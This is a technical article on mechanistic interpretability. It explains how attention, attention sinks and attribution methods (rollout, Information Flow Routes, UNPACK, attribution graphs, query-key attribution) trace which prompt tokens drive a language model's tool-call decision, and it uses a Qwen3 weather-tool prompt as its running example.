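# How information in a prompt reaches a language model's output, and how the routes differ between model families

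## How a language model turns a prompt into its next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, formatting marks) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A program uses these scores to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all such models are transformers or close relatives, and in a transformer an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these networks' outputs by their internal computations. One of its tasks is to find routes, which are paths through a model's positions, layers and components by which information in one token of the prompt affects a later token of the output.

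The routes from prompt to output are harder to find in models that use tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a weather service or a mail program. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a request, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. Prompts for these models get long because they have to describe every tool. The short prompt below is adapted from an example in *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

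| Part of the prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role instructions | You answer questions about the weather. |
| Tool descriptions | get_current_temperature: gives the temperature at a location. get_current_wind_speed: gives the wind speed at a location. |
| Call format | To call a function, write its name and arguments as a JSON object between the two tool-call markers. |
| User's request | What's the temperature in Paris right now? |

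The role instructions, tool descriptions and call format make up the scaffold, the part of the prompt that stays fixed from one request to the next. On a near-identical prompt, the small Llama-based model in Hugging Face's guide requested the temperature function, with "Paris, France" as the location and Celsius as the unit. Its output began with the marker that opens a tool call. Reading the prompt does not show which of its words caused that first token. The word "temperature" in the request is an obvious candidate, but it also appears in a tool's name, and without the line on the call format the model might have answered in plain prose.

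### From a conversation to one sequence

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, and the model never receives a table or a list of messages. A chat template, a small script that comes with each model, writes out the messages in order and inserts control tokens, which mark structure rather than ordinary text. In the format that Qwen's *Key Concepts* documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, each turn consists of a start marker, a role name (system, user or assistant), the content and an end marker. The scaffold goes into the system turn. Each tool appears there as a JSON schema, a structured description of the function's name, purpose and arguments. The prompt does not include the function's code, so the model has only the description to work from.

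After the user's request, the template adds a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (Hugging Face, 2025) shows that if the developer has switched this mode off, the template also inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. The next token is then the first token of the answer. The last position in the text so far is the prediction position, where the model's internal state determines the scores for the next token. In the running example, this position holds a formatting token several tokens after "right now?".

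Qwen's vocabulary holds the tool-call marker as a single token, number 151,657 in the list that a user posted in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*. This makes the choice between calling a tool and answering directly unusually easy to study. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model of the series. With thinking off, they could treat the whole decision as whether the marker gets the highest score at the prediction position. The name of the tool follows a few tokens later. Both names in the example start with "get_current_", so the choice between them becomes visible only where they differ. The model makes that later prediction from text that already includes the call marker.

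Other model families, meaning lines of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, format prompts and calls differently. Mistral's models and IBM's Granite models each open a call with their own marker. Google's Gemma 4 labels the assistant's turn "model" and writes calls in a syntax unlike Qwen's, as the example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* shows. Even two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral base can use different role markers. A fair comparison across families therefore has to use each model's native template instead of one shared string, and some differences between models will come from those templates.

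### What happens at each position

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token. This vector begins the residual stream at that position, a running vector to which every attention layer and every feed-forward layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this view. In notation close to that of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, layer $l$ updates position $i$ by

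$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{l}.$$

The stream does no processing of its own. Anything a layer writes to it stays there for later layers to use, unless some component cancels it by writing the opposite.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, 1,152 in all. Each head multiplies the stream at position $i$, after rescaling it to a standard size, by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Keys, in the picture that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers, advertise what kind of information is available at each position. Queries correspond to what a position needs, and values to what it would pass on. The computation behind the picture is a dot product. For a head at position $t$,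 with queries and keys of length $d$,

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i .$$

The formula on the left is the softmax, which turns matching scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a head at the prediction position could attend to only three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the three values using these weights, and a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, turns the average into the vector $o_t$ that the head adds to the stream. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing, and in many heads the first token receives much of the weight whatever the text (an attention sink). Position encodings, which the formulas leave out, supply the order of the tokens.

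Both sums stop at $t$. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the tool descriptions come before the user's request, so the request cannot alter the internal states at the descriptions. Any matching of "temperature" in the request with the temperature tool must therefore happen at the request or after it, through attention heads that read from earlier positions.

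The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes after attention. At each position separately, it multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

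The model multiplies the final stream at the prediction position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This gives each candidate token a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as the contributions of all heads, all MLPs and the original token vector at that position. They leave out the last rescaling step, which makes the terms slightly dependent on one another. With this sum, we can calculate how much a particular head added directly to the score of the tool-call marker.

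### Why every route passes through attention

A model with no layers, the simplest case Elhage and colleagues analyse, can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding MLPs would not help, because an MLP uses only the information at its own position. In the running example, such a model would predict its first output token from a formatting mark alone, without any information about Paris or tools.

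In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They asked how a small change in the stream at position $s$ affects the output of one head at a later position $t$. The change can act through the value or the key at $s$, and in both cases its effect is multiplied by $a_{ts}$, the weight that $t$ gives to $s$. Applying this result across layers shows that a span of the prompt with no attention route to the prediction position has no first-order effect (the effect of very small changes) on the output there. The theorem rules out few tokens, because softmax weights are positive and almost every earlier token has some faint route to the output, but researchers can use it to identify where they have to look.

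A route may take one step or several. In a direct route, a head at the prediction position attends to the tool description. In an indirect route, a head at the word "temperature" in the request might take in information from the matching tool description, and a head in a later layer might then carry it to the prediction position. For Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues estimate that the direct route accounts for a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input from the prompt, so a good deal of the effect still passes through intermediate tokens. Their inputs were the fields that ordinary software fills in when it calls a model, and the share could well be different for tool descriptions.

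Depth also limits indirect routes. A head in layer 3 can use only what earlier positions hold on entering layer 3, even if a later layer will compute something more useful there. Information that moves to a later position therefore also moves to a later layer. Gong and colleagues observed this in coding requests where a single verb, "write" or "discuss", determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They used activation patching, copying internal states from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run. In early layers, the state at the verb mattered. By layer 24, the state at the prediction position mattered instead, and copying it alone restored the tool call in every held-out prompt. The experiment shows roughly where in the layers the transfer happened, but doesn't identify the heads responsible.

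### Four questions about a route

"Which words caused this token?" runs together several questions, and the methods that answer one of them often leave the others open.

The weights $a_{ti}$ specify exactly where each head attends. In the example, one could list the heads at the prediction position that put most of their weight on the description of the temperature tool.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source position is separable from the content that an attention head moves. Queries and keys determine the source position, while the value matrix and $W_O$ determine the content. A head with nearly all its attention weight on the tool's name might copy the name, or pass on only the fact that a list of tools is present.

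To find out what the output depends on, one has to change something and see whether the output changes. Looking at what the model attends to is not enough. Xu and colleagues describe a call with two inputs, a query and a delimiter, in which the model attended to both but the query alone determined the answer. Across calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs left no visible trace in the output.

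In the running example, the model decides whether to call a tool and which tool to name. Replacing "Paris" with "Oslo" should change the arguments of the call but neither decision. If "temperature" is replaced with "wind speed", the model should still call a tool, but a different one. An output can thus depend on a word that does not affect the decision under study, so researchers need to specify which decision an experiment measures.

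People who use or audit agents have practical reasons to want these answers. Agents send messages and issue refunds, and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) opens with the point that a wrong call can do harm that a retry does not undo. Text from strangers is another concern for auditors. Retrieved documents and tool results enter the same token sequence as the user's instructions, and Qwen's template puts tool results under the user's role. If such a text contains a hidden command, the auditor needs to know whether the next call depended on it. Security software without access to the model's internals can assume, as a precaution, that every output depends on every input, but it then also raises warnings about data the model never used.

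Model families differ in the design of their attention, which partly determines how far an answer for one model holds for another. Some models share keys and values among several heads, and some restrict certain layers to a window of recent tokens. Hybrid models, such as Qwen3.5, replace some of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which move information between positions without using attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, every route from a tool description to the output passes through at least one of its 1,152 attention heads, while in Qwen3.5 some routes can pass through the recurrent layers instead.

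## What attention weights show and what attention heads carry

To compare parts of a prompt, researchers add up the attention weights $a_{ti}$ that a head at position $t$ gives to all tokens of a segment $S$, such as a tool description. The sum is the attention mass on that segment,

$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti},$$

which they usually average over heads, layers or both. Long segments tend to collect more mass. If a head spread its weight evenly, a tool description of 60 tokens would get ten times the mass of a six-token request. Averages also hide specialised heads, since one head with all its weight on the right tool adds less than 0.001 to a mean over the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B.

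Attention mass can fail to predict behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to produce a certain word, which models sometimes disobey. In the hardest cases, the mass on "Do not" averaged 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The mass on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention, though the comparison rests on just 36 matched cases.

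### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Much of the attention in a typical model goes to the first token, the attention sink described in the previous section. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended token for 76% of the combinations of head and attending position. Llama and DeepSeek models behave similarly. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in Mamba, a recurrent architecture without ordinary attention heads.

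Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its internal states are the same whatever text follows. In a Qwen prompt, this token is the marker that opens the system turn. A head that gives this token a weight of 0.7 gets no information from it about Paris or the tools.

Attention sinks seem to originate in the averaging of value vectors (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*). An average of several vectors tends to vary less than a single vector, and the first position has only its own vector, so its output tends to vary more than the output at later positions. A few neurons in the MLPs then amplify this difference. Li and colleagues could create a sink at any position by changing the attention mask or enlarging the variance of a chosen token.

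Value vectors also differ in size. By the triangle inequality, a head's weighted average can be no longer than the weighted average of the lengths:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_{ti} v_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i a_{ti} \lVert v_i \rVert .$$

A head with most of its weight on very short value vectors therefore leaves the residual stream almost unchanged, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that first tokens have much shorter values than other tokens, and keys that point in a direction that matches many queries. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) discusses the idea that attending to such tokens is useful because it slows the mixing of information between positions. Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that also process images, cites an analysis in which sinks encode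 global information that shapes the output. Only sinks after the first token can hold information about the text that follows it.

Attention weights are also hard to interpret because earlier layers mix information across positions. A weight refers to a position, and by the later layers the state at that position holds information about more than its own token. A head in layer 25 that attends to the question mark in "What's the temperature in Paris right now?" may be reading information about the whole request.

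Contributions can also cancel. Two tokens with large weights may push the same logit in opposite directions, or a later head may write the opposite of what an earlier one wrote. Attention weights cannot show this because they are always positive.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

These doubts became a public argument in 2019, when Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* set two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main models used a recurrent network to read each text in both directions, then averaged the network's states with a single attention layer. The tasks included film reviews, hospital notes and question answering.

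Jain and Wallace found that the first condition mostly did not hold. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each word. The mean rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 with an encoder that processed each word separately. This rise would be expected if the correlations were low mainly because the encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer.

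For the second condition, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. On one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. But when the model recognised diabetes from a discharge note, altered weights often changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words provided most of the evidence.

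Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the replacement experiments. The attention layer had been trained with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced its weights with ones that no trained model had produced, chosen separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and with 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve, it is unsurprising that an alternative exists. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

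They then forced the attention weights to be uniform. This barely hurt the classification of news topics (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so that dataset was no use for testing claims about attention. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they trained complete models to imitate the original outputs with attention weights as different as possible. They found such models, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had constructed.

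In a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with the imitating model's. The learned weights evidently contained usable information about which words matter. For anaemia, though, the imitating model's weights worked as well as the original model's.

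Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation is one a reader would accept, while a faithful one reflects how the model arrived at its output. Research on routes needs faithful explanations, and even Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution there, because a model can learn very different weights and still make the same predictions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set weights to zero and found that the items with the highest weights often had little effect on the model's decision. I expect the problem to be worse in current language models, which stack dozens of attention layers.

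### Following weights through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by tracing attention back to the input. They average the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $A^l$ and combine it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what a position keeps in its own residual stream:

$$\hat A^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A^{l} + I), \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

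The product $R$ is called attention rollout. Its entry for two positions adds up all the paths between them, counting each path as the product of its weights. Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow from one position to another. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 adds 0.1 to the rollout entry, and on its own could carry a flow of 0.2.

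Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In another test, they compared the methods with gradients on a pretrained sentiment model, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Neither model had a causal mask, and they warned that in models with one, their methods would favour early tokens unless users normalised for position.

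*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) confirmed this warning by testing the unnormalised versions on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to four billion parameters. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the scored tokens exactly from earliest to latest. This happens because earlier tokens have more paths to the prediction position. With 28 layers, the token immediately before the prediction position has only 28 such paths, while a token at a distance of 100 has roughly $3 \times 10^{27}$. When a method adds up many weak paths, its scores can depend more on the number of paths than on the content.

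Jin and colleagues instead score only the best path. They treat each connection as a resistor whose resistance is one divided by the connection's weight, and look for the path with the lowest total resistance. This score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing a token, while the correlations for rollout, flow and plain distance never exceeded 0.37. For the token that held the answer, the best path almost always made a single jump to the prediction position.

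Attention weights thus predict influence fairly well in this setting, despite the objections to them. Accounting for the length of the value vectors didn't help. But Jin and colleagues scored a dozen words per prompt, mostly from records and filler text, and attention sinks cause the most trouble when one compares such words with the first token. Their prompts had at most 307 tokens and every answer was a single token, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a long list of tools.

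### What one source token adds to a logit

To see what a head carries from each position, we can take its output apart. In the previous section's formula, the matrix $W_O$ multiplies a weighted sum of value vectors. Because this multiplication is linear, it can apply to each value separately:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, u_i, \qquad u_i = W_O W_V \tilde x_i .$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream at position $i$, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the value. The transformed value $u_i$ is what the head would add to the stream if it gave position $i$ all its weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes the length of $a_{ti}u_i$ as a better measure of attention than $a_{ti}$ alone.

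The length still leaves open which output token benefits. To find out, we take the dot product with $w_y$, the column of the unembedding matrix for a candidate token $y$:

$$c_{ti}(y) = a_{ti}\,\frac{w_y^\top u_i}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the final rescaling of the stream at the prediction position $t$, held at its value from that run. The quantity $c_{ti}(y)$ is the direct logit attribution for one source token through one head. Summing it over all source positions gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of $y$.

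Suppose a head at the prediction position attends to three tokens, and we want to know its effect on the logit of a tool's name. This example uses invented numbers.

| Source token | Attention weight | Push on the tool's logit at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Tool name in the description | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| User's request | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

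The first token has 3.5 times the attention weight of the tool name but contributes less than a tenth as much to the logit. The request lowers the tool's logit, but neither the request's weight nor the length of its transformed value shows this. In total, the head adds 0.77 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.2 if all other logits stay the same.

The head may also change other logits. If the tool name's value also pushes a rival tool's logit by 4.0, its contribution of 0.80 doesn't affect the choice between the two tools. To compare two tokens, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) replaces $w_y$ with the difference between their columns. In the weather prompt, these would be the tokens at which the two tool names diverge.

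Direct logit attribution also leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. When information takes an indirect route through the word "temperature" in the request, the head at that word has a direct contribution of zero because it does not write to the prediction position.

Even the direct contributions can be hard to survey. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained to be readable that continues "The cat is much bigger" with "than". A head reading "bigger" and an MLP unit that responds to words such as "longer" and "more" each contributed 2.9 to that token. A conventional model spread the same prediction over about 1,200 contributors.

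### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extends the analysis of transformed values from single heads to the whole network. The method draws a graph for one prediction, in which every position has two nodes per layer, one for its residual stream after attention and one for its residual stream after the MLP. The edges into each node are the vectors that sum to it. A node after attention receives the position's earlier stream, plus one vector $a_{ti}u_i$ for every head and source position. A node after the MLP receives the stream after attention and the MLP's output.

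To measure an edge's importance, the method compares its vector $z_j$ with the sum $y$ at the node:

$$p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take three vectors, (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), whose sum is (4, 1). The size of the sum is 5, and the vectors lie at distances of 1, 3 and 6 from it. Their values of $p_j$ are therefore 4, 2 and 0, and their importances 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The third vector, which points away from the result, gets nothing.

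The extraction of the routes runs from the output back to the input:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store its internal states.
2. Start at the last layer's node at the prediction position.
3. Compute the importance of all edges into the current node. For attention, add up the importances over heads that read from the same source position.
4. Keep the edges above a threshold $\tau$, and add the nodes they come from to the list of nodes to visit.
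5. Repeat until the list is empty. The remaining edges and nodes are the routes.

Ferrando and Voita set $\tau$ to 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 Small and to 0.01 for Llama 2. Layer normalisation, the rescaling before each component, is nonlinear, so they treat its scale as a constant for the run.

The method is fast because it needs only one pass through the model. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 sentences, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching, which has to rerun the model for each change to an internal state. It also works on any text, while patching normally needs a second, carefully matched prompt for contrast.

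Their first test used a task whose mechanism other researchers had already traced by patching. GPT-2 Small had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads from the earlier work, plus others that appeared in nearly every example. The extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, so these heads probably contribute to language processing in general rather than to this task specifically.

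In Llama 2 7B, some of the most important heads had simple functions, either reading mainly from the previous token or joining the pieces of a split word. Other heads mattered mostly for code, for languages other than English, or for addition but not subtraction. Most layers added almost nothing to the residual stream at the first full stop in a text, and for later positions the full stop functioned much like the token that marks the beginning of the text. It is therefore an attention sink in the middle of a prompt, and in a tool-using prompt it could well fall inside the role instructions.

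### Signs, targets and the query side

Ferrando and Voita's importance scores are never negative and do not depend on which output token is being explained. Chen and colleagues list both properties in their comparison of attribution methods. Each score measures how much of an internal state came from an edge, so on the same prompt the scores would be identical whether one was explaining the output "get_current_temperature" or a rival tool.

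The method also follows information only through the values. It takes each attention weight as given and assigns no credit to whatever produced it. For example, the word "temperature" in the request might change the query at the prediction position and so cause a head to attend to the right tool. The method would not credit the word for that effect, though the word could still appear in the routes if it makes up enough of the state at that position.

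Chen and colleagues address these limits with UNPACK, a method that also needs only one run and changes nothing inside the model. It begins with the direct logit attribution of every component at the prediction position, for a chosen output token. These signed amounts are the credit that it passes back. A head with credit $I$ divides it among its source positions according to

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{a_{ti}\,\langle u_i, d\rangle}{D},$$

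where $d$ is the direction of the target token at the start and, further back, the direction of the output that the component's layer actually wrote. The denominator $D$ is essentially the sum of the terms $a_{ti}\langle u_i, d\rangle$. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, this sum gets close to zero and the shares explode, so UNPACK keeps $D$ at no less than 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values. For the head in the worked example, the credits come out almost exactly as before, at 0.07, 0.79 and −0.10.

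The next step splits each source position's credit into three equal parts. One goes to the components that built the position's key, one to those that built its value, and one to those that built the query at the attending position. The method treats MLPs similarly, with neurons in place of source positions. The procedure repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens. A word that only helped direct a head's attention can now receive credit, and a word that worked against the output can receive negative credit.

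Chen and colleagues could check these branches against earlier patching experiments on the sentence about Mary and John. Some heads in GPT-2 Small copy a name to the output, and others change the copying heads' queries to steer them away from the repeated name. Across 100 prompts, the steering heads appeared in UNPACK's results on the query side of the copying heads every time, with a median rank of 1 among the upstream heads. They appeared on the key side in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10.

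Another experiment measured how much credit a name gets when it is also the target. In control sentences without a repeated name, UNPACK assigned a name 23.9% of the positive credit when it was the target and 8.7% when the target was an unrelated name. Information Flow Routes assigned 7.2% in both cases. In sentences with a repeated name, UNPACK's credit for the second occurrence fell to 7.3%, which fits a mechanism that suppresses the repeated name.

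Signed credit made little difference when the aim was only to rank tokens by importance. Chen and colleagues erased the words of 300 sentences in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured how much the target's probability differed between the two orders. The difference was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for the older Information Flow Routes and −0.001 for a random order. UNPACK is more useful for finding out whether a token supported one particular tool, and whether it did so through a key, a query or a value.

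In Pythia, a series of open research models, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component feeds later ones. They then removed its output from the input of either the later heads or the later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, removing the output of higher-scoring components tended to worsen prediction more, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

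Some choices in UNPACK are conventions, especially the equal split between key, query and value. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2 and Pythia, neither of which is built for tool use. The credit UNPACK gives a component also differs from that component's causal effect. Components in the first layer got a lot of credit whether or not a sentence contained a repeated name, as if they supplied a constant background. Chen and colleagues could recognise this only by comparing each prompt with a matched one that lacked the repetition. In layers 2 to 6, the components known from patching appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts, while the first layer's share hardly changed.

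## Why a head attends to one token rather than another

Even if the methods above show that a head at the prediction position read the name of the temperature tool, they don't explain why it attended to that name rather than the wind-speed tool's. UNPACK passes some credit back to queries and keys, but it sets how much they receive by convention.

The place to look is the attention score before the softmax. In terms of the rescaled residual streams at the attending position $t$ and the source position $i$, the score is

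$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\tilde x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \tilde x_i}{\sqrt d}.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each state when the other is held fixed. So if each state is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. The most useful parts would be features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable property of the text. The table splits an invented score for the temperature tool's name into four terms, one for each pair of features.

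| Query-side feature | Key side: "temperature" | Key side: "name of a tool" |
|---|---|---|
| "user wants a temperature" | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| "about to name a tool" | −0.2 | 2.0 |

The score at the temperature tool's name is 5.2. Suppose that "name of a tool" is equally active at the wind-speed tool's name but "temperature" is absent. Then only the right-hand column contributes, and the score is 2.4. After the softmax, the temperature tool's name gets $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, times as much weight as the wind-speed tool's name. The right-hand column increases attention to tool names in general, and the left-hand column accounts for the difference between these two.

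In a real model, researchers first have to find the features. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a substitute network that researchers train to reproduce the output of an MLP layer using only a few active units per token. These units are its features. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a cross-layer version at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

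$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'} .$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The output $\hat y^{\,l}$ approximates the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Training penalises both the approximation error and feature activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it and output tokens it promotes.

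For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference from the true MLP output. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their values from the original run. Features then affect one another linearly, apart from each feature's own threshold.

An attribution graph describes this modified model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths between them, including paths through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

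Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale those entering each node to sum to one, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The series $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$ gives the combined strength of all paths between two nodes. Keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

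Freezing the attention weights leaves a serious gap in the graphs. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose "B", the label for 1945. The graph traced this answer to features at and just after "B" in the prompt, but it did not show how the model picked that option over the other two, because this choice happened in the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in such cases. A list of tools in a prompt has much the same form as a list of answers, so I expect the same problem there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freezes attention in its graphs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

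### Query-key attribution

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Their procedure applies the bilinear split to the heads that matter for a given graph:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. This is a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few active features, plus an error.
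2. Build a graph whose edges join features in adjacent layers. An edge between distant layers could pass through exponentially many chains of heads, while an edge between adjacent layers passes through one head at most, or several in parallel.
3. Split the attention part of each edge by head. The share of a head, its "head loading", depends on its attention weight and on how well the content it moves matches the target feature.
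4. For the heads with the largest loadings, write the query-side and key-side states as features plus a bias and an error. Multiply out the score and sort the pairs by size.
5. Strengthen or weaken a feature on only one side of these heads, and check whether the attention and the output change as expected.

For the multiple-choice question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about "B". On the key side, the important features marked a correct answer. They interacted with query-side features active when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question, and with the constant bias on the query side. These heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for one. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into option A or C. The model's answer changed,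 which they took as support for the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

In a sharper test with another prompt, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow and answered "Yes". Some of its heads attend from a colour to an object when the two fit together, and others when they clash. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer to "No".

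The split explains a score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to search by hand for the ones that kept a head from attending to a competing token. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, also add influences that are not in the residual stream. Working with adjacent layers makes attribution through the MLPs nonlinear, so a result may hold only for the prompt being studied.

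Several heads can also do the same job. In a test on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3–10% of the heads to alter the prediction, probably because later heads compensated for earlier ones. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

### The same head on other texts

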